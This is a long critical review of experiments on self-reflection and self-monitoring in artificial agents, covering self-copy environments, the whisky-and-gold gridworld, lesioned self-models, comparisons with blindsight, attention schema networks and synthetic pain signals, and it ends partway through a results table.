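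The paper treats its examples as too simple for practical benchmarks, so it combines two of them with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In effect, the player has two joysticks that differ only in colour, and loses points for using a different one from a simulated copy of the agent. In one version the copy had seen only zero rewards, and in the other it had half the agent's learning rate. DQN and PPO were run with and without the reality check for 10,000 episodes, using ten seeds. The learning curves show that the check significantly improved both agents in both versions.

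These results do not show that the agents learned anything about themselves, because a programmer supplied the check. Alexander and colleagues reasonably call the check self-reflective, since it compares the agent's past with its own policy. But it helps by making the agent's hypothetical behaviour so simple that the environment becomes easy to predict. It would not help with Tempting Button, where the altered history differs only in its latest observation. The agent would still have taken every past action, so the copy never freezes.

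### How far the argument holds

The weights depend on program length, which depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, or formally of universal Turing machine. A contrived machine can put almost all the weight on a single environment. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody knows what would make a machine natural. They think the reality check plausibly raises an agent's score under a natural choice, because environments that punish freezing seem contrived. The score also can't be calculated exactly, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

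Another difficulty is that the sum includes ordinary environments, which ignore their extra input. A capable agent can therefore earn part of its score without self-reflection, and the total doesn't show how large that part is. Comparing each extended environment with a matched control that never uses the copy would help show how much of the score depends on self-reflection.

Memorised rules can also do well in individual environments. "Never push a button" earns +0.5 per turn in Tempting Button, and an agent that had memorised the sequence of rooms could earn more. The formal definition generates this sequence by a fixed rule, so the agent could tell that it was the simulated copy if it saw a button in a room that should have none. It would then earn a full point every turn by pushing real buttons and refusing imaginary ones. Averaging over many environments partly solves this problem, because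 any environment that favours a fixed rule has a counterpart with the rewards reversed.

Averaging doesn't deal with agents that learn by comparing their own habits. Suppose an agent pushes every button for 1,000 turns, pushes none for the next 1,000, and then keeps whichever habit earned more reward. It will settle on not pushing, because its copy also stops pushing during the second period, but it will never have considered what it would do in a room with a button. One could call this comparison self-reflection, but then the requirement is much weaker than the word suggests. Tempting Button requires an agent to respond to the consequences of its dispositions as well as its individual actions, and an agent can learn to do that by trial and error over whole policies.

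The measure also depends only on behaviour, real and hypothetical. By definition, the environment must respond identically to any two programs that compute the same agent. The program that counts matches on the ring would therefore get the same score as the table that lists its answers.

Running a copy of the agent is easy for small programs but harder for large deployed systems. Alexander and colleagues require that copies created and trained identically within one run of a program act identically. They had to modify DQN and PPO to meet this condition, and agents that read and write a shared file would violate it. A language model with fixed weights is in one respect easier to copy than a learning agent, because the tester can run it on an altered conversation with the same random numbers. A system that searches the web or writes to shared storage is harder to copy, because its next action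 may depend on outside replies and the copy's requests could have real effects. Testers would also need access to the weights or the provider's help.

Some extended environments are impractical even for small agents. One rewards the agent for acting as it would if its history had happened in reverse. Each turn adds an event at the beginning of the reversed history, so the environment has to train another copy of the agent from scratch. Over 100,000 turns, this would take about five billion training steps.

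### A drink that changes the agent

Simpler tasks can also make success depend on how the agent will act, and Leike and colleagues included one in their 2017 gridworlds. Reinforcement learning theory usually treats the agent and its environment as strictly separate, but a real agent is a program running on a computer that is part of the world it acts in. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) had set out formal models of agents that can change their future policy or goals. In the gridworld version, called whisky and gold, an agent can change itself by accident.

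The gold is the goal square. Reaching it earns the usual 50 points, minus one for each step, and a flask of whisky on the way is worth 5. Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random, to 0.9. If random moves are equally likely in all four directions, the agent then goes the way it intends only about a third of the time (0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325). The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky, so it has a chance to adapt. Walking around the flask takes six steps and earns 44 points. Walking through it takes four and would earn 51 if the drink had no effect.

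Whether an agent learns to avoid the whisky depends on how it estimates the value of a move. Q-learning adds the immediate reward to the value of the *best* next move (leaving aside the discounting of later rewards). The best plan after drinking is still to go straight to the gold, so Q-learning counts the drink as a gain of 5 points. A related method, Sarsa, adds the value of the next move the agent *actually* makes, including random ones. It therefore learns that drinking leads to a long walk that loses points.

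Leike and colleagues tested both methods with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The version with Q-learning drank the whisky and scored lower, while the version with Sarsa learned to avoid it. The researchers left out A2C because it has no exploration rate of this kind for the drink to change. Rainbow normally uses several actual rewards before it relies on an estimate. With three, the Q-learning version would quickly have learned to avoid the whisky too, so the researchers reduced the number to one to keep the comparison clean.

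In a sense, the Q-learner is wrong about itself, since it values the drink according to a plan that it won't be able to follow. The Sarsa agent avoids this mistake without a self-model, because it only has to learn that things go badly after the drink. It would learn the same thing from a patch of ice that made it slip for the rest of the episode. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses a version of the task close to the ice example, in which a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time after the drink, while the agent's own exploration setting stays the same.

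The same substitution is needed when the player has no exploration rate. A version of the gridworlds on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, overrides most of a human player's moves after the whisky. Language models need something similar, which makes some recent results hard to interpret. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text picture of the grid without explaining its rules. The average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, and the researchers consider the task nearly solved. But the highest average, from GPT-5-mini, is above the 44 points available to an agent that avoids the whisky. The scores within each set of runs varied by about three and a half points, as a roughly even mixture of 44s and 51s would. GPT-5-mini therefore probably drank the whisky in about half of its episodes and was not impaired by it, in which case its score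 is little evidence of robustness to self-modification.

The drink clearly did have an effect in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had to write out a whole sequence of moves in advance, knowing that the drink, marked W, was worth 5 points but not what else it did. With fixed instructions, both models took the drink in every episode of the final round and typically scored 1, the score for taking it and making four moves without reaching the gold. When the models could review their results and rewrite their instructions between rounds, they switched to the detour after one round and scored 44. They needed only to see their rewards to make this change. In other runs, which added a warning after each dangerous move, one model wrote instructions to treat W as a wall, whatever reward it seemed to offer, but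 did not mention that W changes how the agent acts.

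## Removing the self-model from a trained agent

Extended environments treat the agent as a black box and score only what it does or would do. Experimenters can also build a self-model into an agent, train the agent, and then remove the self-model to see what changes. Phua did this with small gridworld agents in a December 2025 study. Without their self-models, the agents answered as accurately as before, but their confidence was no longer related to whether their answers were right. Much of this follows from how Phua connected the agents' parts, so it matters which findings could have come out differently.

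### A bet on one's own answer

On Phua's board, one of two cues appears briefly in a marked zone, partly hidden by noise. The agent then walks to one of two other zones to show which cue it saw. On half the trials, a signal appears after the answer, and the agent reports its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the answer was right and loses one if it was wrong. Lower confidence counts as declining the bet, which leaves the score unchanged.

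Information moves through the agent along fixed routes:

```
view --> recurrent state --> workspace --> action
                |                |            |
                +---------> self-model <------+
                                 |
                            confidence
```

The recurrent state is a set of 64 numbers that carries information from one step to the next. The workspace, which Phua modelled on global workspace theory, has four slots of 16 numbers each. New entries go into the first empty slot, or overwrite the first slot if all four are full.

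The self-model takes 89 numbers as input: the recurrent state, a 16-number summary of the workspace, how strongly the agent leans towards each of its seven actions, and two measures of uncertainty. It has no direct input from the board. The self-model computes its own summary from these numbers, and the confidence output depends only on that summary. The action policy takes its input from the workspace, bypassing the self-model. Phua designed the agent this way so that removing the self-model would leave its answers intact.

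The agent learned by imitation, not from reward. A solver with perfect knowledge of the task supplied the right move at every step of 4,000 episodes, and the agent was trained to match them. Whenever the agent had to answer, a separate training signal taught its confidence output to predict whether the answer it favoured was correct. The self-model therefore learned about the agent's own errors, since the solver makes none. Phua used imitation to avoid the accidents of reinforcement learning, and acknowledges that this leaves open whether an agent could learn such confidence from reward alone.

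### Scoring confidence by hand

Type-2 AUROC is the chance that an agent is more confident on a correct answer than on a wrong one. Suppose an agent gives three correct answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with confidence 0.7 and 0.3. This makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. If the agent had reported 0.7 every time, all six pairs would be ties and the score would be 0.5.

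The "AUC" part of the name stands for the area under a curve. *How to measure metacognition* explains how to draw it: pick a level above which confidence counts as high, and find the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that pass it. Lowering the level step by step gives these shares for the same five answers:

| Confidence counts as high above | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass |
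|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The curve plots correct answers on the vertical axis against wrong ones on the horizontal. Its height is 2/3 over the first half of the horizontal axis and 1 over the second, so the area under it is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2, which is 5/6 again.

The score depends only on the order of the values. Dividing all five by ten leaves it at 0.83, although an agent that is right three times in five and never reports more than 0.09 is badly underconfident. *Measuring metacognitive performance* counts it as an advantage that the score is unaffected by general over- or underconfidence. The score therefore doesn't measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, although Phua uses that word for it. According to *The future of metacognition research*, the score still changes with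 performance on the main task, so comparisons are safest between agents of equal accuracy.

Phua's comparison meets that condition. Across 20 seeds, the intact agents answered correctly in 88.5% of trials and had an average type-2 AUROC of 0.92. When Phua replaced the self-model's summary with zeros, accuracy was 88.2%, but the AUROC was exactly 0.50 in every seed. When Phua disabled the workspace and left the self-model in place, the AUROC averaged 0.492.

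### What the wiring guarantees

Once training ends, the confidence output is a fixed function of the self-model's summary. If that summary is zero on every trial, the output is the same number on every trial, whatever the agent has learned. Every pair of trials is then tied, so the score must be 0.5. Phua reports a confidence of 0.54 ± 0.02 after the lesion. Since the score was exactly 0.50 in every seed, the ± 0.02 almost certainly reflects variation between seeds, not between trials.

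The design also explains the unchanged accuracy. The action policy takes no input from the self-model, so removing the self-model cannot change the answer on a given trial. The 0.3-percentage-point difference presumably comes from small variations between the two test runs.

Phua ran two further controls, replacing the summary with noise and shuffling it, and the score again fell to about 0.50. These controls are uninformative because the confidence output draws only on the summary, and if the summary is unrelated to the trial, the confidence must be too.

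The score of exactly 0.50 has some value as a check on the software, because a score of 0.6 after the lesion would have revealed a connection between the parts that Phua hadn't intended. But the score is not evidence that monitoring in general needs a self-model, because an agent whose confidence output read the workspace directly might have done just as well.

Phua calls the result a double dissociation, the neuropsychological term for two lesions with opposite effects, as when one patient can speak but not understand and another can understand but not speak. Removing the self-model produced only half of such a pair. The other half would be an agent that answers at chance but can still tell which of its answers are right, and disabling the workspace did not produce one.

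### Findings that could have come out differently

The wiring did not guarantee that the intact agents would reach 0.92. The self-model had access to useful information, but the agents still had to learn to find it during training, and in one seed the score stayed near 0.5. Phua traced this failure to a workspace whose contents barely differed between right and wrong answers. A confidence module can also end up useless without any lesion. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026) describes one added to an agent that settled on an almost constant output during ordinary training.

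Training also determined what the self-model's summary contained. The summary varied along only about two dimensions, although the input had 89. It predicted correctness somewhat better than a standard compression of the same size, which keeps whatever varies most in the input. Training had therefore selected information relevant to correctness.

This doesn't yet show that the self-model represents the agent richly enough to justify its name. Its input includes how strongly the agent favours each action. Errors are more likely when the favoured action is only slightly ahead, so a program could compute a reasonable confidence estimate from the size of the lead alone. Comparing the self-model with that calculation would show how much the self-model adds.

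The result with the workspace disabled is more informative than the main lesion. The agents declined more bets (13.6%, against 4.4% with the workspace on), and their confidence did not track their accuracy. A monitor with nothing to monitor might have been expected to report high confidence, because nothing contradicts it. The wiring did not guarantee the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, because the self-model could still read the recurrent state, which may have held the cue. If the action policy, without its usual input, always chose the left zone, for example, it would be right whenever the cue called for left, and a self-model that still had the cue could identify those trials. But the agents had never encountered an empty workspace in training, so they may have had the information and been unable to use it.

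He and Wu (2026) measured how much damage of this kind a lesion can do in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*. They trained small language models in which one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. The modules can combine this information only through a workspace. With the workspace off, optimal guessing from one module's memory would still correctly answer 46–53% of the questions that require both modules, but the models answered only 21–27% correctly. The lesion had removed information and had also left the network in a state it had never been trained to handle.

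Lesions also don't show what a part computes. If the question is where the football is, the first module might send the name of the person holding it, and the second module would then look up that person's location. Or, if the first module has access to both kinds of fact, it might compute the location itself and send that. Cutting the connection ruins the answer in both cases. He and Wu therefore replaced the message with one from another story. In the original story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. After the swap, the output is "room" if the second module ignores the message, "kitchen" if it passes on a finished answer, and "hospital" if it looks up Bill in its own memory.

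In the four main models, the swap produced the looked-up answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap. Two other models, which differed only in their training data, both failed when He and Wu cut the connection. One passed on finished answers in 511 of 512 cases, and the other looked up the answer in all 512. A corresponding experiment on Phua's agent would swap only the action strengths that the self-model receives. If confidence depended entirely on those strengths, the self-model would be passing on how strongly the policy favored an action.

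A lesion can also fail to reveal a part that the model uses. He and Wu gave two models a second route between the modules, and the models then got only 22 and 6 fewer of 512 answers right when the workspace was switched off. But swapping messages moved 76 and 134 answers to the looked-up place, while random noise of the same size moved 3 and 2.

He and Wu's work also suggests how to make Phua's lesion more informative. In some of their models, the answering module could read both memories without the workspace, but switching the workspace off still lowered its accuracy by 75 percentage points. That dependence came from training, since the wiring did not require it. In Phua's agent, the equivalent would be to let the confidence output read both the workspace and the self-model. If its score still collapsed without the self-model, the agent would have learned to rely on the self-model.

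### The comparison with blindsight

Phua presents the agent without a self-model as an artificial counterpart of blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process input from the eyes. They can often identify what is in the blind part of their visual field with better-than-chance accuracy, but report little or no awareness of seeing it.

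In *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, Thorat and Chopra (2026) recount a betting experiment, much like Phua's, with the best-known patient, GY. Persaud and colleagues made the patterns much fainter in GY's normal field, so that he judged their positions about as well there (76% correct) as in his blind field (79%). He reported seeing the patterns on 43% of trials in the normal field and 3% in the blind field. He could bet on his answer or take an even gamble, and he bet about equally often in the two fields (66% and 69%). But his bets matched his accuracy better in the normal field, with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.30 in the blind field.

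These correlations can be converted to type-2 AUROC, the scale of Phua's scores. If all the figures describe the same trials, GY bet on about 76% of his correct answers and 42% of his wrong ones in the blind field. With only two levels of confidence, type-2 AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between those rates, which gives about 0.67 in the blind field and, by the same method, 0.79 in the normal field. GY's score was lower in the blind field but still well above the lesioned agent's 0.50, which suggests that his self-monitoring there was weakened rather than missing.

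The damage is also in a different place. GY's lesion affects an early stage of vision that both his answers and his confidence may depend on, whereas Phua left intact everything that feeds the agent's answers. GY tended to answer "no" when asked whether anything was there, but this tendency disappeared when the experimenters let him guess. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* reports a suggestion by Ko and Lau that impaired metacognition could explain the tendency, which would make his case more like the agent's.

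Researchers also disagree about what the human experiments show. In an earlier study, GY bet high after only 48% of his correct answers in the blind field, and Persaud and colleagues took this as evidence that he was unaware. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* argues that changing the size of the bet can shift this percentage by itself. Seeing may also be separable from judging one's accuracy, an objection made in the title of *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*. Phua's agent has no counterpart to GY's reports of seeing, so the effects of its lesion can be compared only with his betting.

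Some researchers doubt that brain damage dissociates performance from awareness. *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* reports that the two were closely linked in a patient called ST, and attributes many earlier findings to how experimenters asked patients about their experience. *The nature of blindsight* presents evidence for unconscious vision. For example, patients are better at telling two stimuli apart than at saying whether one is present, even after correction for differences between the tasks. Phua's experiment cannot help settle this, because an engineer can separate answers from confidence in an agent whether or not brain damage ever does so in people.

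### Fewer slots and more noise

Phua's second experiment tests the workspace. In a five-by-five room, the agent sees two cues, waits, and then reports them one after the other. It got both reports right in 99.5% of episodes with all four workspace slots, 28.1% with two, and none with zero. Phua had routed the cues only through the workspace, so the agent was certain to fail without any slots, as were the two comparison agents that had no workspace.

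The drop with two slots was not inevitable, since two slots could in principle hold two cues. Phua likens it to people failing when they have to remember too much. But these agents had trained with four slots, which the policy reads as one long list, and Phua removed half of the list only after training. Training agents with two slots from the start would show whether the drop came from too little capacity or an unfamiliar input.

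Phua also reports that a "broadcast index", intended to measure how widely the slots share information, fell from 0.66 with four slots to 0.03 with two. Nearly all of this drop follows from the number of slots. For each slot, the formula takes the similarity to every other slot as a share of the total, squares these shares and subtracts their sum from 1. When four slots are equally similar, each has three partners with a share of 1/3, so the index is 1 − 3 × (1/3)², or 0.67. With two slots, each has one partner with a share of 1, so the index is 0.

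In the third experiment, Phua added random noise to the workspace. Agents without a self-model dropped from nearly perfect decisions to 75% correct when the noise was only about 4% as large as the signal. Agents with a self-model stayed above 75% correct even when the noise was 50% as large as the signal, the highest level in the main test. They remained robust when Phua switched off the self-model and let the policy read the workspace directly, which suggests that their robustness did not come from the self-model filtering out noise.

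This lesion was informative because the filtering explanation predicted the opposite result. Phua therefore attributes the robustness to something broader in how these agents were built and trained, but still proposes that a workspace spreads information while a self-model provides quality control. A smaller comparison with five seeds is another reason for caution, because two of the five self-model agents did fall to 75%, at noise of about 17% on average.

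### A brain measure that fell

Neuroscientists can assess consciousness in patients by sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and measuring how complex the electrical response is. They measure this by compressing a record of the response, since a varied response compresses less than a repetitive one. Phua adapted the method by injecting a burst of noise into the agents and compressing a record of their internal states.

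The agent with a shared workspace had the lowest complexity score, at 0.33, against 0.78 for an agent with only a recurrent state and 0.84 for one with no memory at all. This is the opposite of what would be expected if complexity rose with integration, as the method's use in people might suggest. Phua suggests that parts that depend on one shared store tend to change together, which makes the record repetitive, and that a poorly organised network can look complex because it reacts erratically. The storage rule may also contribute, since a slot keeps its contents until something overwrites them. The other two agents have no workspace, so the measurement must have used a different part of them, and the scores may not be comparable. Phua treats the result as a warning against applying the measure to engineered agents without new validation, not as evidence against its use in people.

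Phua states that none of the agents is conscious and describes them as reference implementations, or working versions of mechanisms that theories propose. The experiments don't establish that the agents lack consciousness, although few people would dispute it for networks of this size. If Phua is right, an agent can pass tests based on higher-order and workspace theories without being conscious. This applies the small network argument of Herzog and colleagues to trained agents.

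## Training agents with and without self-monitoring

Researchers train similar agents with and without a self-monitoring part and compare their scores. This tests whether an agent can learn its task without the part, which a lesion can't show. Keeping the agents similar is difficult because an agent with the extra part usually also has more weights, more inputs and one more thing to learn, and any of these can change its score.

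### A spotlight and a map of it

*The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) reports the best-known comparison. The agent plays catch on a board of ten by ten pixels. A ball, shown as one black pixel, falls for ten steps, first diagonally and then straight down, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom row. Above that row, every empty pixel turns black at random half the time, which makes the ball hard to see. Only a three-by-three square, the agent's spotlight of attention, is free of this noise. The spotlight starts on the ball, and the agent can move it one pixel per step. The agent gains half a point for each step the ball is in the spotlight and loses half a point for each step it isn't. It gains 2 points for catching the ball and loses 2 for missing it.

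The attention schema is a second board that shows only where the spotlight is. Wilterson and Graziano trained agents for 150,000 games with this board either working or blank, using five seeds. Agents with the schema scored about 3.5 of 5 points for tracking, which means the spotlight covered the ball in about 8.5 of the ten steps. Agents without it scored about 0.4, or about 5.4 steps. Agents with the schema were also better at catching, scoring about 0.8, which is equivalent to catching 70% of the balls.

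Both groups had the same network and number of inputs, so size does not explain the difference. Wilterson and Graziano argue that missing information doesn't explain it either, because the noise-free square is visible in the picture. This is true in principle, but the square is hard to find. A three-by-three patch of pure noise has at most one black pixel about 2% of the time (10 of 512 patterns), and the spotlight has 64 possible positions, so a single frame often contains a false candidate. An agent could also work out the spotlight's position by adding up its own moves, but this one's memory stored past pictures, not past moves. The second board in effect gave it a running total of those moves.

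The experiment shows that an agent can learn a task much more easily when it has ready access to the state of its own attention. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that an agent with a larger network or longer training might have succeeded without the schema. The agent also didn't have to build the map, which was correct from the start. But Wilterson and Graziano argue that it must have learned the predictive part, such as how the spotlight moves and what happens when it leaves the ball, because it could not have played well otherwise.

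Wilterson and Graziano also ask whether the agent is conscious, and answer "yes and no". The "yes" depends on accepting attention schema theory's account of why people believe they are conscious. The agent has a rudimentary version of the information that the theory says produces this belief, because its score depends on something other than the ball and paddle, which also moves and can be directed. They say they want to deflate the mystique of consciousness, not to make a grand claim about their agent.

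### A square the agent moves itself

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent could develop an attention schema by itself, and when one would be useful. They kept the ball game but no longer linked the two boards. The second board still contained a black three-by-three square, which started each game at the spotlight's position, but the agent now moved the square and the spotlight separately. It received no reward for keeping them together.

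With noise at 50%, as in the original game, the agent learned to use the square and played as well as one whose square followed the spotlight automatically:

| Agent | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the square itself | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square follows the spotlight automatically | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Moves the square itself, then square moves at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
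| Moves the square itself, then square removed | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent did not simply make the square copy the spotlight. Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the spotlight's position, where chance was 1.6%. It was right 60% of the time from the picture alone, 61% from the square alone and 81% from both. The square gave hints that filled gaps in what the picture showed. (A square moving at random still allowed 40%, because it starts with the spotlight and drops one row per step, as the spotlight does.)

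The square helped most at 50% noise. If every pixel outside the spotlight is black, the spotlight stands out and the agent hardly needs a reminder of where it is, and if there is no noise, the ball is visible everywhere. This pattern is better evidence that an attention schema is useful than a single comparison would be, because it ties the benefit to how hard the agent's attention is to locate. The match is only rough, however, since the separate network gained most from the square at 25% noise.

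Unlike in the original game, the agent had no memory of earlier frames, which Piefke and colleagues removed to save computation. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the square became the only place where the agent could freely store information for its next step, and removing the square also removed that memory. They acknowledge that an agent with memory, or a larger network, might locate its attention better from the picture. They also trained only one agent per noise level, so their narrow error margins measure variation between games but not between seeds.

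### Judging another's attention

Attention schema theory also predicts that modelling one's own attention should help with modelling the attention of others. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) tests this with teams of agents in two small worlds. In one, agents try to keep wandering ghosts out of view, and in the other, two agents clean a maze. The study compares five ways of combining attention with a recurrent module. In the version based on the theory, the module learned to predict the outcome of the agent's attention and could switch parts of that attention off. This version did best across ten seeds, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. They also tested variations of this design, and one that predicted attention but could not switch any of it off was not among the best two, so the control may matter as much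 as the prediction.

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) adapted the same design to networks that classify images. They recorded the attention of one network, the sender, as it classified images, then trained another, the receiver, to distinguish genuine records from scrambled ones. The receiver's accuracy averaged 80.9% when both networks had an attention schema, 70.6% when only the sender had one, 54.6% when only the receiver had one and 52.8% when neither did, compared with 50% by chance. A schema in the sender improved accuracy much more than one in the receiver, although both effects were statistically significant.

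Self-knowledge may not explain the effect of the sender's schema. In networks with a schema, attention was recorded after a switch had set some values to zero, while the other networks had no switch. Scrambling a record also scatters its zeros, so a receiver might learn to detect misplaced zeros. Testing a sender that has the switch but isn't trained to predict its own attention would show how much the prediction contributes. Farrell and colleagues checked whether a schema makes networks better at learning any second task, and found no significant advantage when that task was another set of images (d = 0.20, p = 0.46). This is evidence against a general benefit of complexity, but a comparison with a network of equal size is still needed.

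In a further experiment, pairs of networks coloured the same picture, with neither seeing which pixels its partner was about to choose. They shared a reward that fell steeply with overlap:

reward = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

A hundred new pixels earn 50 points without overlap but only 18.5 if a single pixel overlaps. Over 15 repetitions, the average reward was 2.04 when both networks in a pair had a schema, 1.91 when only one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema made the network easier to predict, but a network whose partner colours very little can colour a lot at little risk, even if it can't predict what its partner will do.

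In the 2026 position paper *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues claim that attention schemas have "consistently" improved performance on cooperative tasks. Two of the four studies they cite are the ball games, in which a single agent plays alone, so they don't test cooperation. Of the other two, one has results that its authors call preliminary, and the other has the confounds just described.

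### Becoming easier to predict

If a schema does make a network easier for others to read, one reason might be that learning to predict oneself changes what there is to predict. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews. Some of the networks also had to predict their own activations, the numbers that their inner units produce. Training minimised a combined error:

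*L* = *w*_c *L*_c + (*w*_s / *n*) (*â* − *a*)²

*L*_c is the classification error, *a* is the list of *n* activations and *â* is the network's prediction of them. The two *w*'s set how much each part counts. Training can reduce the second part by improving the prediction or by changing the activations themselves. For example, if a unit produces 2 half the time and 4 half the time, and the network always predicts 3, the average squared error is 1. If the outputs halve to 1 and 2 and the prediction halves to 1.5, the error falls to 0.25, although the prediction is no more accurate relative to the size of the activations.

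Premakumar and colleagues found that self-predicting networks became simpler. The weights in their final layer were more tightly clustered, and their real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many parameters effectively matter, was lower. The effect was generally stronger when self-prediction counted more in training. The researchers removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring, so the networks they compared had the same structure. Accuracy on the digits did not improve, and the smallest networks failed to learn them properly when self-prediction counted most.

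This may reflect the pressure to be predictable more than self-knowledge. In the digit networks, the layer that made the prediction received the activations it had to predict, so it could have simply copied them. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a more demanding task, in which a network learns to predict how a change to its internal structure would affect what it does. The network could not do this just by copying its current activations.

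### A belief about pain

*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) describes gridworld agents that monitor something like a mood. Each agent lives on a seven-by-seven grid and collects a point for every step it spends at the food's location. In the stationary version, the food stays put for 2,500 steps. In the changing version, it moves to another corner every 1,250 steps over a 5,000-step lifetime. The agents use Q-learning, but they learn from a subjective reward, which is a "happiness" score minus a weighted belief that they are in pain. Happiness can combine the food reward with comparisons of that reward to the agent's expectations and to a fixed aspiration level.

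The belief comes from a hidden Markov model. Such a model describes a state that nobody observes directly and that changes from step to step with fixed probabilities. Each state also produces visible signs with fixed probabilities, so the signs can be used to estimate the state. Here the state is pain or no pain, and the sign is "noxious" when happiness is negative and "harmless" otherwise. Petrowski and Gašić used two versions, adapted from a model of human pain:

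| Probability | Normal | Chronic |
|---|---|---|
| Pain follows pain | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Pain follows no pain | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Noxious sign during pain | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Noxious sign without pain | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Let *b* be the current belief in pain. In the normal model, the expected chance of pain at the next step is *p* = 0.3*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*). After a noxious sign, Bayes' rule gives the new belief as 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). The belief starts at 0.22, rises to 0.70 after one noxious sign and to 0.75 after a second, then drops to 0.08 after a harmless one.

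In the chronic model, a noxious sign is equally likely with and without pain, so it provides no information about pain. The belief depends only on the transition probabilities and stays at about 0.78. An agent with "chronic pain" therefore subtracts the same amount from its reward at every step. Petrowski and Gašić say that this model approximates a constant deduction.

The pain agents did significantly better than agents without pain in 21 of 28 comparisons. These are some of the scores from the changing world, for the best agent of each type:

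| Happiness based on | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1,586.5 | 3,101.8 | 4,142.5 |
| Food and expectations | 2,371.0 | 3,814.0 | 4,214.6 |
| Aspiration level only | 4,171.1 | 4,173.1 | 4,178.1 |
| All three | 4,194.6 | 4,210.0 | 4,235.5 |

The largest gains do not depend on any information about the agent. When happiness is based on food alone, it is never negative, so every sign is harmless and even the normal model's belief settles at about 0.05. That nearly constant deduction was enough to almost double the score. A likely reason is that Q-learning usually starts with all its estimates at zero. With a small deduction per step, squares the agent has tried and found empty get lower estimates than untried squares, so the agent keeps exploring. Without the deduction, empty squares all stay at zero and the agent wanders.

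An aspiration level has the same effect, because the agent falls short of it at every step without food. Adding pain barely helped comparison agents that already had an aspiration level, and all seven comparisons without a significant gain involve one. In the changing world, the best agent with pain beat the best agent without it by about 1% (4,235.5 against 4,194.6). The margin was slightly smaller in the stationary world (2,310.6 against 2,291.1), but there the normal model, which can carry information, beat the chronic one.

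Comparing only the best agents also gives groups with pain an advantage. Petrowski and Gašić tried 312,130 reward settings in each world and compared the winner from each group. Pain has six possible weights, so a group with pain can contain up to six times as many candidates as the matching group without it, which gives it more chances of a lucky score. In the changing world, a typical average over 300 runs is uncertain by about 10 points. If all settings were equally good, the best of ten would score about 16 points too high and the best of sixty about 24, unless the winners were retested on fresh runs. Luck of this size could account for the gaps of 2 and 7 points in the third row of the table, but not for the gaps of more than a thousand in the first.

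The best agent's performance is also a poor guide to a typical agent's. Among agents whose happiness used food and expectations, the chronic model produced both the highest score in the changing world and the worst performers. Someone who added it without searching for the best agent might well have made an agent worse.

### Modules that the agent ignored

Ying Xie's April 2026 study, *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, uses stricter comparisons. The agent's world is a one-dimensional loop 100 units long, with five pieces of food and two predators. The agent gains 1 point for eating food and loses 5 when it is caught. A wave of danger occasionally sweeps through the world. Three recurrent networks, one fast, one medium and one slow, process the agent's observations and share information through a workspace.

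Xie added three self-monitoring modules. The first produces a confidence value, a measure of surprise at the agent's next internal state, and weights for how much attention each of the three networks should get. The second predicts the agent's internal states five steps ahead. The third produces a "felt duration", which adjusts how much the agent values later rewards. In the add-on design, the agent receives the modules' outputs as extra inputs, which it can use or ignore.

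The comparison agents included one without modules and another without modules but with wider networks, which gave it about as many weights as the agent with modules. If this larger agent does as well as the agent with modules, extra capacity is enough to explain the result. Another control had the modules but trained them to predict random targets. Xie used 20 seeds per condition and measured success as food eaten per death over the whole training run. In the changing version of the world, predators alternate between fast and slow phases, 30% of the food is poisonous but looks the same as safe food, and the agent's observations are noisy.

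| Agent | Weights | Standard, 10,000 steps | Standard, 50,000 | Changing, 10,000 | Changing, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modules | 26,700 | 0.74 | 1.38 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Larger, no modules | 38,649 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.18 |
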